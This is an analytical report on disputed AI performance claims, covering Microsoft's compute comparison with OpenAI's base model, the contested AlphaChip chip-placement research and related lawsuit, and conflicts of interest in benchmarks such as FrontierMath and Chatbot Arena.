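The highest and lowest results differ by a factor of eight, but Microsoft's past practice helps narrow the range. According to zrss's Chinese reading notes, *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, Microsoft's technical report on an earlier model put its main training runs at 500 to 1,000 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, MAI-Base-2 would have been trained on 40 to 80 trillion tokens, using 1.9 to 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. A run of 50 trillion tokens would have used only 18 percent of the chips' top 16-bit speed,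 which is low but believable, since a mixture of experts has to move a lot of data between chips and the 38 days may include interruptions. The estimates above 10²⁶ look unlikely because they would require more than 2,700 tokens per active parameter.

Microsoft therefore probably used between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations. If Suleyman's ratio is right, OpenAI used four times that, or roughly 8 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶, for the base model behind GPT-5.6. Outsiders have no comparable figures for how many chips OpenAI used or how many days its run took.

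### What "a twelfth of DeepSeek" can mean

The same arithmetic rules out one reading of the DeepSeek claim. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining*, Magic, an AI developer that wants to automate coding, says that it matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base with about a fiftieth of the compute, and that this was around half of what GPT-3 took. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule of thumb gives 3.2 × 10²³ operations. Magic's claims therefore imply that DeepSeek's model took fifty times half of that, or about 8 × 10²⁴ operations.

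Microsoft's run was therefore at least twice as large as DeepSeek's, and perhaps six or seven times as large, so MAI-Base-2 cannot have used a twelfth of DeepSeek's total compute. Microsoft's published claim is about efficiency, meaning how much compute each company's method needs to reach the same score. Suleyman may have meant this too, but some listeners could easily have thought he meant total compute.

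Efficiency ratios depend heavily on how a developer measures them. Magic and Microsoft compared themselves with the same DeepSeek model, but Magic arrived at a ratio of 50 and Microsoft at 4 to 12. Magic's tests include private code, and a company that trains mainly for code will look especially efficient on code. Both figures may be correct, but a single efficiency ratio doesn't show which tests were used to produce it.

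It is also unclear whether the one-quarter figure in the OpenAI comparison refers to compute used or to efficiency. According to 凤凰网, Suleyman was comparing the compute each company actually used. If he was comparing efficiency, the above estimate of OpenAI's total compute has no basis.

### Why scores for base models can mislead

Suleyman based the October comparison on tests of how well each base model predicts text. The usual measure is *log-perplexity*. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, records the probability the model assigns to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The score is the average of this value over every token in the test text, and lower is better. A score of 0.819 corresponds to a typical probability of 44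 percent for the correct token, and 0.878 to 42 percent.

On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's internal scores in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed that developers use the measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. Suleyman replied the same day with a score for MAI-2 Base, evidently the model in Microsoft's claim. Microsoft had tested it on OpenAI's text, with OpenAI's permission. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Microsoft scored the model at 0.819 and its previous base model at 0.878. Suleyman wrote that this put MAI-2 Base "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6.

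In October, he had reportedly said that Microsoft's model was better. Both statements can be true, since the private tests may have used different text. But if the model had clearly won on OpenAI's own test, he would have had good reason to say so. The November score is the best public evidence on the claim, and it fits a rough tie with GPT-5.6's base model better than a lead.

Even that comparison depends on the test text. Raschka describes OpenAI's test text as held-out code, so the score shows little about how the models handle prose or mathematics. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Thinking-1* compares base models on four kinds of text (code, question answering, science and math), and a model that leads on one can trail on another. OpenAI also chose the text and has presumably tracked its own scores on it for years, which may favor its models.

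Another problem is that Microsoft may have trained on copies of the test text, which would favor its model. "Held-out" means only that OpenAI kept the text out of its own training data. Microsoft's previous base model learned partly from code on GitHub, according to the reference site labindex. If OpenAI's test includes public code, MAI-Base-2 may have been trained on some of it. In the post that Faisal quotes, Suleyman did not mention any check for this.

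Different *tokenizers*, the programs that split text into tokens, can also make scores incomparable. Suppose one developer's tokenizer splits a 1,000-byte file into 250 tokens and its model scores 0.82, while another developer's tokenizer splits the file into 300 tokens and its model scores 0.70. The first model predicted the file slightly better despite its worse score, because its total penalty over the file is 205 and the second model's is 210. Measuring in bits per byte, by converting the total penalty to bits and dividing it by the number of bytes, avoids the problem. *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* (O'Shei, 2026) raises this objection to Pachocki's proposal. The objection does not affect the November comparison, because Suleyman wrote that Microsoft's model uses OpenAI's tokenizer. He suggested using bits per byte when developers' tokenizers differ.

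A small error in a score can also produce a large error in the estimated compute, because scores improve slowly as compute grows. Suppose that each doubling of compute lowers the score by 3.4 percent. Quadrupling it would then lower the score by about 7 percent, which is also the gap between Microsoft's two models. An error of 0.01 in one score would shift the estimated compute by more than a quarter. OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out text, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), and smaller samples tend to produce larger errors.

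Finally, customers never use the base model. OpenAI's scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and is far more capable. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress between them came almost entirely from post-training and teaching models to reason. Microsoft could therefore match OpenAI's base model and still ship a worse product than OpenAI, or ship a better product built on a weaker base model.

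The comparison also leaves out OpenAI's head start. *The Sol Also Rises*, by mtslive, reports that OpenAI finished pretraining the GPT-5.6 base model, code-named Spud, in March 2026. Microsoft finished about six months later, when better methods would have let most developers reach the same score with less compute. By late November OpenAI had models scoring below 0.8, so Microsoft had caught up with an older OpenAI model. That is still a considerable achievement for a company that had recently relied on OpenAI for its best models.

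### Microsoft's interests

As a shareholder, Microsoft loses if people believe the claim. Its stake in OpenAI is worth about $135 billion, according to Ehsan, so a 1 percent fall in OpenAI's value would cost Microsoft about $1.35 billion on paper. The claim could also make it harder for OpenAI to raise the money to pay for its large cloud orders from Microsoft.

Microsoft gains from the claim as a competitor. It plans to license the new model's weights, the files containing its parameters, to "trusted partners" through its Foundry service. It also spent $115.95 billion on capital projects in its 2026 fiscal year, and investors would be glad to hear that each dollar now buys more AI. Efficiency claims can hurt a company that sells compute, as DeepSeek's hurt Nvidia, but Microsoft both sells compute and needs a lot of it, so the effect on its business is harder to predict.

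Microsoft's interest as a licensee is weaker than it appears, because under the April amendment it no longer shares revenue with OpenAI and keeps its license for years. It therefore has little to save on OpenAI's models and no renewal to negotiate soon. Ehsan argues that when Microsoft answers a query with its own model, it keeps the margin it would otherwise have paid a partner, but this applies better to other developers whose models Microsoft buys, such as Anthropic.

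Suleyman's position may explain the remarks better than any of these. In March, Microsoft moved him from its Copilot products to the unit that builds models, so his standing depends on how good the models are. He was also speaking to employees whom he wanted to keep and motivate. According to Ehsan, he told them that Microsoft had been "set free" to pursue its own ambitions at the frontier. He therefore had reason to choose the most flattering of several accurate comparisons.

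### A comparison that only Microsoft could make

OpenAI sells access to its finished models but does not release the base models behind them, so an ordinary competitor could not have run the October tests. Suleyman reportedly said that Microsoft made the comparison confidentially, using technical information it held about OpenAI's models. Microsoft presumably had this information through its license and its access to OpenAI's research.

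This access makes the claim more credible in one respect, because Microsoft may know how much compute OpenAI used, whereas another rival would have to guess. But it also means Microsoft can state a conclusion while confidentiality keeps the evidence private. OpenAI could check the figure for its own compute, but it did not reply to Business Insider. It did allow the November score to be published, which is the nearest thing to a public response, but that does not mean it agrees with what Suleyman told staff.

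The access also makes "a quarter of the compute" harder to interpret, because a company that can read another's research may be able to skip experiments that the other had to run. Microsoft says it trained its earlier model, MAI-Thinking-1, without distillation (training on the output of other companies' models), but that does not rule out learning from OpenAI's methods. There is no public evidence that Microsoft used those methods for MAI-Base-2, and the contract may have allowed it to. If it did, the ratio would partly reflect the value of OpenAI's research.

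In June 2026 Microsoft AI published a detailed technical report on MAI-Thinking-1. It appears not to have published an equivalent for MAI-Base-2 by early December, nor does any outside group appear to have scored the model. Misreporting remains possible, and nobody has publicly alleged it. A few disclosures would let outsiders test the claim:

- **Compute:** the number of operations in each company's pretraining run, with the same rule for counting failed runs and preliminary experiments.
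- **Scores:** results for both base models in bits per byte, on several kinds of text written after September 2026, which neither company could have used in these pretraining runs.
- **Access:** permission for an outside tester to run both base models. One of Microsoft's licensees could do this for MAI-Base-2 if Microsoft includes the base model and the license allows publication.

Microsoft could supply its part of all three without OpenAI's consent. It is up to OpenAI to disclose how much computing power GPT-5.6 used, and without that number nobody outside the two companies can check Microsoft's claim to have used a quarter as much.

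## Google's chip-design research and the allegation that it was used to sell cloud services

Outsiders have had far more opportunity to test Google's older claim that its AI could lay out parts of a computer chip at least as well as human engineers. Google released the research in April 2020, and *Nature* published a later version in June 2021. A Google manager who had tested the method alleged in court that the claim was fraudulent and that Google had risked misleading a company with which it was discussing a $120 million cloud contract.

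### Laying out a chip by trial and error

Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks. Each block contains large components called *macros*, mostly memory, and many small logic gates, all connected by wires. Placing the macros badly lengthens the wires, so signals arrive late and the chip uses more power. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues wrote in their 2021 *Nature* paper, *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design*, that engineers spent months on this work and waited up to 72 hours for software to evaluate each attempt.

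Google's method, later named AlphaChip, uses *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts its behavior to raise the score. AlphaChip places the macros one at a time on a grid. A simpler program then positions clusters of gates, and AlphaChip receives this score:

score = −(wire length) − 0.01 × (congestion) − 0.01 × (density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, and density measures how crowded the components are. AlphaChip receives no score until it has placed the last macro, so it gets little information about which moves were mistakes. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip as the first to treat the task as a reinforcement-learning problem, but criticizes it for learning little from each attempt. Google addressed this by pretraining the program on 20 other blocks for 48 hours, then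 running it for up to six hours on a new one.

Mirhoseini and colleagues claimed that AlphaChip took under six hours to produce layouts "superior or comparable" to those of humans "in all key metrics". They reported results for five blocks of Google's own AI chip, the TPU. AlphaChip's worst timing violation, the largest delay to any signal, was smaller than the human engineers' on all five blocks. But the sum of its violations was larger on three of them, and on one of those it was 170 nanoseconds against the engineers' 98, so "comparable" is a generous description of that result.

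### Challenges from inside and outside Google

Satrajit Chatterjee, a senior engineering manager at Google, had the job of assessing whether the company could sell the method. His team compared it with *simulated annealing*, a technique from the 1980s that makes random changes to a layout, keeps every change that improves it and sometimes accepts one that makes it worse, to avoid getting stuck. According to Chatterjee's *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), an internal study in March 2021 found that the two methods did about equally well on most blocks, but that annealing was faster and did better on crowded blocks. A member of the AlphaChip team reproduced the results.

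Chatterjee and several others then wrote a paper called "Stronger Baselines", a draft of which leaked in 2022. They reported that six hours of annealing beat AlphaChip even when AlphaChip had 48 hours of pretraining and six more hours on the same blocks. RePlAce, an academic program from the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), produced 26 percent better wire length than AlphaChip with about a hundred-thousandth of the computation.

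Google refused to let Chatterjee and his co-authors publish their draft paper. *That Chip Has Sailed*, a reply to critics by Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), quotes a court declaration that an internal committee found the draft's experiments did not support its claims. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean say they gave the committee short scripts that produced much better AlphaChip results than the draft reported. Chatterjee says the committee was not independent because its chairman reported up to Dean, the head of Google's research division and a co-author of the *Nature* paper.

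Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), at UCSD, ran the first major test of AlphaChip outside Google. Google had released much of its code in January 2022, but it supplied two important parts in a form that others could run but not read, so the UCSD team rebuilt those parts. Annealing and commercial software both outperformed AlphaChip on modern public chip designs.

Igor Markov, a chip-design specialist, combined the two sets of results in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (Markov, 2024). He produced no new data but objected that the *Nature* paper's six-hour figure leaves out the pretraining and that the paper does not describe the human engineers' qualifications or how hard they tried. He also considers it misleading to credit AlphaChip with the timing improvements, because AlphaChip's score does not measure timing. He accused Google's researchers of selective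 reporting and misreporting, which Goldie and colleagues deny.

### Google's reply and a second test

Goldie and colleagues argued that the UCSD team had not tested Google's method at all, because the team had skipped pretraining and so removed the method's main advantage, its ability to learn from earlier chips. They compared this to judging a Go program that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the team had used too little compute, stopped training too early and chosen chips made with old technology, for which the scoring formula might need adjusting.

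Cheng and colleagues redid the work to answer these objections. A journal accepted the resulting paper, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, in December 2025.

| | *Nature* paper | UCSD, 2023 | UCSD, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 48 hours on 20 blocks | None | Google's own pretrained model, released in 2024 |
| Processes collecting trial layouts | 512 | 26 | 256 |
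| Graphics processors | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Chip technology | 7 nanometers or smaller | 45 and 12 nanometers | 45, 12 and 7 nanometers |

The remaining gap in compute probably matters little. Google's engineers recommended an eight-processor setup in 2022 and wrote that extra collecting processes speed up training without improving the final layout.

The second test covered three designs, each in three technologies, for a total of nine cases. Annealing scored best on Google's own formula in six cases, and AlphaChip in the other three. Commercial software from Cadence produced the shortest wires in eight. AlphaChip did better than annealing on total timing violations in more than half the cases. On one large design, AlphaChip used about 21,500 processor-hours, compared with 896 for annealing.

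The team also ran the one block that Google has made public, a processor called Ariane:

| Method | Score on Google's formula (lower is better) | Wire length | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, Google's published run | 0.787 | Not given | Not given |
| AlphaChip, pretrained, run by UCSD | 0.761 | 0.94 m | 55 |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 m | 11 |
| Cadence's software | 0.946 | 0.75 m | 0.02 |
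| Human engineers | 1.126 | 0.93 m | Under 12 |

The first two rows matter most because they show that the UCSD team got a better score from AlphaChip than Google had published, which makes it hard to argue that the team ran it badly. The table also helps to explain how both sides could claim to have won, since the winner depends on the measure. Cadence's layout had the shortest wires but a worse score than AlphaChip's. RePlAce's wires were also shorter than AlphaChip's in most of the nine cases, but AlphaChip nearly always scored better.

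The formula's score poorly predicts the quality of the finished chip. Cheng and colleagues studied 30 AlphaChip layouts with good scores and found a rank correlation of 0.40 between score and final wire length, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlations between score and the two timing measures were below 0.1. Machine learning often uses weak proxies successfully, as Goldie and colleagues had replied to a similar finding in 2023, but a better score on a weak proxy is only weak evidence of a better chip.

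Google was right about some things, including that pretraining helps. The pretrained version scored better than the untrained one in nearly every case, and it could handle a 532-macro design on which training from scratch failed. The 2023 study had also suggested that AlphaChip benefited from position data produced by other software, but this effect largely disappeared in the second test.

The replication therefore showed only that, on public designs and with Google's own pretrained model, AlphaChip does not generally beat well-tuned annealing or good commercial software and needs far more computing power. Google could still object that the main comparison did not use DREAMPlace, a program it now recommends for placing the gates. The UCSD team left it out because they were assessing the claims made in 2021.

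### What the private chips leave open

Nobody outside Google can repeat the five comparisons in the *Nature* paper, because Google has not released the TPU blocks used in them. It has also not released the 20 blocks used to pretrain the public model. Markov worries that those 20 may have included circuits also used for testing, which would inflate the results. Goldie and colleagues say this did not happen, and Markov has no direct evidence that it did.

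Some of the critics' evidence is also hard for outsiders to check, because the 12-nanometer results from UCSD rely on a manufacturer's confidential data. Goldie and colleagues said in 2024 that they had asked more than ten times for the files behind the 45-nanometer results and had not received them. The UCSD team says that all the data for its later study are public.

Google's best private evidence for AlphaChip is a blind study from May 2020 on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked layouts without knowing which method had made them, and seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one commercial program on 13 blocks, lost on four, and tied on three. Against another, it won on 15, lost on one, and tied on four. Google says its software licenses forbid it to name the products in a public comparison.

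Chatterjee described what is apparently the same study in a 2021 email to Dean. He wrote that AlphaChip's 13 first places came from eight variants of the method, while the commercial programs ran on default settings. About a third of one program's runs had failed, and the researchers had counted the failures as losses.

Blind ranking does not correct for this. Suppose a team tries eight variants on every block and enters the best one against a single run of a rival program. If all nine results are equally likely to be the best, the team wins eight times in nine, or about 18 blocks out of 20, with a method no better than its rival's. The real variants were surely similar to one another, so the advantage would have been smaller. But a score of 13 to 4 means little without the number of variants the team tried, which Goldie and colleagues do not give.

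AlphaChip's developers put more weight on Google's use of the layouts. Google used AlphaChip for 10 blocks of one TPU, 15 of the next and 25 of the one after, and the developers say the margin over human experts grew each time. Markov suggested that Google might be using inferior layouts to support the paper. That seems unlikely, since a worse TPU would hurt Google far more than an embarrassing paper. Google's use of AlphaChip is good evidence that its layouts are fit for production, but it doesn't show that annealing or commercial software would have done worse on the same blocks, which is what the critics dispute. An auditor with access to the blocks could run that comparison.

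In September 2023, *Nature* warned readers that critics had questioned the paper's performance claims, and it began a second peer review. Goldie and colleagues quote an April 2024 message in which an editor told them that "there is little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* removed the warning and published an addendum by the researchers. Markov replied that the addendum answered none of his main concerns and that its new results came from another private block. The journal's decision favors Google, but it came more than a year before the second UCSD test.

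### The prospective cloud customer

Chatterjee's complaint concerns a seller of chip-design software, which he calls "Company S". In 2020 Google was discussing the cloud contract with Company S while testing AlphaChip against Company S's software. Chatterjee told colleagues that Company S wanted the contract largely because it hoped to do joint research with a leader in AI. He feared the company would sign because it believed it would fall behind without Google's technology. If so, the claim about AlphaChip would have helped sell computing power even if Google never sold AlphaChip itself.

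The complaint quotes emails from 1 September 2020 about what to tell Company S. Chatterjee's manager, Anand Babu, wanted to make clear that AlphaChip was "not yet a universal win". Anna Goldie, one of the project's leaders, preferred to say that it had compared favorably overall. She added that if Google said it did not want to turn AlphaChip into a product, Company S would "naturally assume" that it had not compared all that favorably. Chatterjee wanted to tell Company S this outright.

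Chatterjee presents this as proof that Goldie was deliberately withholding information to win the contract. The email partly supports him, because she was choosing a vaguer message over a plain one. But she also expected Company S to draw the less flattering conclusion, which makes it less likely that she planned to deceive it.

His later emails weaken the claim that Google misled Company S. In November 2020 he wrote of a "potential fraud" that his team had prevented. In June 2021 he told Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that he and Babu had already given Company S the gist of their findings, with the team's agreement. The complaint does not say whether Company S signed the contract. It also alleges that the *Nature* paper, which left out the unfavorable results, was a fraud on Alphabet's shareholders.

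Eli Collins, one of the executives in the 2020 discussion, wrote that he saw no cheating, only researchers who were excited about early results and perhaps hyped them. He also described a skeptic "rationally worried about the negative consequences of overselling a key partner", evidently meaning Chatterjee. Five months later, Collins delivered Google's written warning to Chatterjee for making "uncredible claims" of fraud and academic misconduct.

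### Google's answer and the court's ruling

Google fired Chatterjee in March 2022. He says the firing came after he told his superiors he would take the matter to Pichai and Alphabet's board. He sued that May. Google called the dispute "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips", according to Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer's Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). A Google investigator stated under oath that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud, but Chatterjee denies saying this.

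In July 2023 a California judge, Frederick Chung, tentatively refused to dismiss the claims of whistleblower retaliation and wrongful termination. Google had already won dismissal of other claims. Chung rejected the argument that an internal personnel matter cannot also involve a report of unlawful conduct. At this stage a judge decides only whether the alleged facts, if true, would support a claim, so the ruling does not address whether Google committed fraud.

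The allegation that Google misused the research to sell cloud services remains unproven. No later ruling, verdict or settlement appears to have been reported. Even a verdict for Chatterjee might not have settled whether there was fraud, because California law protects an employee who had "reasonable cause to believe" that he was reporting a violation, even if he was mistaken.

### The critics' interests

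According to Goldie and colleagues, Markov held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells chip-design software. Synopsys could lose business if customers believed that a free program from Google was better. Goldie and colleagues also say that he co-wrote "Stronger Baselines" and did not disclose this in his 2024 critique. That is a serious omission, because he presented that draft as one of two separate evaluations that confirmed each other. His article is best read as a commentary on those two studies, one of which he co-wrote.

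Andrew Kahng, senior author on the UCSD studies, also helped create RePlAce, which the *Nature* paper claimed to beat, so he had a reputational reason to find fault with AlphaChip. But he had also reviewed the paper for *Nature* and written a welcoming commentary, which he later retracted. Withdrawing public praise is embarrassing, so his change of mind carries more weight than criticism from someone who had opposed the method from the start. Chatterjee was seeking damages from Google, and his verified complaint gives his side of the dispute. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean were defending their best-known work on chip design, and their employer uses TPUs and rents them out.

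These interests matter most for claims that only one side can check, such as those about the blind study or the quality of the TPU layouts. They matter much less for the second UCSD test, because Cheng and colleagues published their code and several outside researchers have reproduced their annealing results. Repeating the AlphaChip half costs more, but a run on Google's public Ariane block would cost around $1,800 at the cloud prices the team quotes, about $33 an hour.

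## Benchmarks paid for or shaped by the companies they measure

Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI can repeat Microsoft's private comparison of their base models. Outsiders can learn more when an independent group gives every developer's model the same test. But hard tests are expensive to make, and developers have the money and a reason to want them. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and could see most of the answers. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, large developers privately tested many versions of a model before choosing one to publish.

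### FrontierMath and its sponsor

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, announced FrontierMath, a math benchmark, on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped make it, and leading models solved less than 2 percent of the problems (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024, *FrontierMath*). The problems were new and unpublished, so models could not have learned the answers from the internet. Epoch did not mention that OpenAI was paying for the work.

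On 20 December, OpenAI announced its o3 model. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, said in a livestream that every available model scored under 2 percent, while o3 "in aggressive test-time compute settings" scored over 25 percent, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the processing a model uses while answering. Epoch now thanked OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not say that OpenAI had the answers.

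In January 2025, a contractor for Epoch posted *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the web forum LessWrong. The contractor objected that Epoch had not actively told contributors who was paying, although they had signed confidentiality agreements and been instructed not to email about the problems. The contractor believed that most of them expected the questions and answers to stay private. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's founders, apologized in a reply. He wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding and OpenAI's access, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder.

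Epoch AI then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it had all the questions and solutions except for 50 solutions that Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it could not share the problems unless OpenAI agreed in writing. Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the sponsorship. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only in time for o3's announcement.

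The contract only partly explains why some contributors did not know that an AI company was sponsoring the work. Epoch AI acknowledged that it had always been free to tell contributors this, but it told only some of them. The omission mattered to mathematicians who might have declined to write problems that a developer could use to improve its models, and to anyone who read about o3 in December and assumed that OpenAI had never seen the test.

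### Whether OpenAI's score was fair

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called the presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*). He wanted OpenAI to say how far it had trained on the material, directly or indirectly. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on it, and OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide o3's development. The second assurance matters because a developer can benefit from a test without training on it, by trying many versions of a model on the problems and keeping the one that scores best.

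Epoch tested the released o3 itself and published a score of about 10 percent on 18 April 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *OpenAI's o3*). OpenAI's higher score from December probably came from a version that used more computing power, and OpenAI also published a lower score at the time, so the difference does not show that OpenAI lied.

OpenAI had also used an earlier version with 180 problems, according to systems-analysis.ru, and the collection had since grown to 300. The new problems cannot explain the whole gap, because a model that solved 45 of the original 180 (25 percent) would still score 15 percent on all 300 if it failed every new one. The rest of the gap must come from the model itself or from how each tester ran it.

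The low score is also some evidence against cheating. OpenAI had the solutions to most of these problems, so if it had trained the released o3 on them, o3 should have scored much higher than 10 percent. OpenAI could still have trained only the December version on them, but nobody has produced evidence that it did.

The 50 withheld solutions allow a more direct check, since a model that has learned the other answers should do noticeably worse on those problems. In January, Besiroglu wrote as if this set already existed, while Epoch's lead mathematician said the institute was still developing it. The economist Paul Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* criticized the confusion and argued for testing o3 on problems that nobody at OpenAI had seen. OpenAI would still receive the 50 questions, and a developer could pay mathematicians to answer them. Because the set is so small, a model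 that can solve 10 percent of such problems might solve anywhere from one to nine of the 50, depending on luck, so the check could expose wholesale memorization but not a modest advantage.

The evidence establishes that disclosure was late and incomplete, but not that the score was false. OpenAI did not sell compute at the time, so it had the same conflict of interest as any developer that pays for its own test. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and supplied it with compute, stood to gain from o3's success, especially since o3 got its best score by using more compute. There is no sign that Microsoft was involved in FrontierMath.

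### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A model that leads another by 50 points should therefore win 57 percent of their contests, and one that leads by 100 points should win 64 percent.

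The main criticism of the site is *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), which uses records of 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Eight of the paper's 13 authors worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the site, and the paper discloses this. To find models that developers were testing in secret, the researchers also collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had trained it. Models can answer this question wrongly, and 14 gave no usable answer.

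| Developer | Sold compute in early 2025? | Private variants found on the main leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | No | 27 |
| Google | Yes | 10 |
| Amazon | Yes | 7 |
| Cohere | No | 4, as part of the study |
| OpenAI | No | 2 |
| Nvidia | Yes | 2 |
| Alibaba | Yes | 1 |
| xAI, Reka and StepFun | No | 1 each |

Meta tested more variants than the four compute sellers combined, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for images. The researchers identified no variants from Microsoft or Anthropic. Every developer gains from a high rank, and selling compute does not seem to have made a company more likely to test heavily. However, the count covers only three months, during which Meta was preparing to release Llama 4.

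Meta's case also shows how a score can mislead. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena, as the site is now called, said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that its Llama 4 entry was customized to appeal to human voters. Arena then had to add a separate entry for the version the public could download.

Developers that connect their own models to the site receive the prompts those models answer, so they can learn from the site as well as advertise on it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 models with downloadable weights together accounted for 29.7 percent. Some of the difference arose because the site showed some models more often than others. One Google model appeared in as many as 34 percent of the sampled contests in a day, while the highest daily share for the small developer Reka was 3.3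 percent.

To test whether Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different shares of it in the training mixture. When the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the model's win rate against a Llama model rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena prompts. Its score on a general knowledge exam fell from 66.5 to 65.9 percent. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge instead of voters. That is a good reason to doubt the size of the gain on the real leaderboard, but training on the site's prompts would probably improve a model's results there too.

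### Publishing the best of many variants

Suppose a developer enters ten identical copies of a model whose true score is 1,200. After 3,000 votes each, luck typically moves a score up or down by about 6 points, so one copy might score 1,193 and another 1,208. The highest of the ten scores will average about 1,210. If the developer publishes only that score, the measurement is real but overstates the model by about 10 points.

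In practice the variants differ, so the developer also gains by finding one that is truly better. The table assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, an illustrative value from Singh and colleagues.

| Variants tested | Average gain if all are identical | Average gain if they differ | Luck's part of the gain if they differ |
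|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 points | 32 points | 3 points |
| 27 | 13 points | 42 points | 4 points |
| 50 | 14 points | 47 points | 4 points |

Singh and colleagues simulated variants that differed in quality and found a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants. Arena replied that they had chosen the spread in quality arbitrarily, and that its own analysis found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests. The two figures are not directly comparable, because Arena simulated identical variants, where any gain is luck.

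Arena's technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, defends choosing the better variant as "part of a benchmark's job". The reply is right that luck explains little of the gain when variants differ, and fresh votes after release reduce luck's effect further. But the chosen variant is the one best at winning votes, and it may be no better at anything else. A competitor that enters only one model also cannot choose among variants. Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped over this kind of cherry-picking.

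Singh and colleagues also tried it on the site. Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1,069 and 1,052. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. The margins of error overlap in both pairs, so these trials are weak evidence about the size of the effect.

Arena denied favoring large developers, saying that anyone could test as many variants as its capacity allowed and that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. It nevertheless changed its rules in May 2025. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena, as the site was then called, marked the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The April 2026 version of the rules, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, extends a similar label to every model that a developer first tested anonymously.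 A developer that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model.

Arena has not adopted the two proposals that would do most to prevent selective reporting. Singh and colleagues proposed that it publish every variant's score and limit how many variants each developer could test, perhaps to three at a time. Under the current policy, a developer can still withdraw a variant, and Arena shares the results of anonymous tests only with the developer. Readers therefore can't tell whether a published model was the only one its developer tested or the best of 27 variants.

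### Evaluators that sell to the developers they rank

Some companies sell training data to developers and also rank their models. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (Bansal and Maini, 2025) gives the example of Scale AI, which listed OpenAI and Cohere as customers while ranking their models on its own private leaderboards. Such a company has a financial reason to design tests that suit its customers. It may also favor them unintentionally if the people who write a customer's training data also judge the models' answers. Bansal and Maini did not see this effect in Scale AI's rankings at the time. Maini worked at DatologyAI, which itself curates training data.

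The researchers simulated unintentional bias by using two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two companies' staff. Each model wrote answers to 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained one copy of a small Mistral model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies' responses to about 800 new prompts. GPT-4o chose the copy trained on its own answers 50.7 percent of the time, while Claude chose that copy 39.1 percent of the time. On an Arena-style scale, the copy trained on GPT-4o's answers was 7 points ahead when GPT-4o judged and 81 points behind when Claude did.

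The choice of judge affected the results, but the experiment does not show that both judges were biased. Bansal and Maini calculate a separate "self-bias" for each judge, but both calculations use the same difference of 93 judgments, which could have come entirely from one judge's bias. Human annotators may also behave differently from AI models.

Bansal and Maini propose that evaluators publish a "Financial Incentive Statement" declaring their business relationships with the developers they test. They also suggest barriers between staff who sell data and staff who run evaluations, like those financial firms keep between departments with conflicting interests. A Financial Incentive Statement would have disclosed the business relationship behind FrontierMath to its contributors and readers in November 2024. Someone would still have to check separately whether a test favored a customer.

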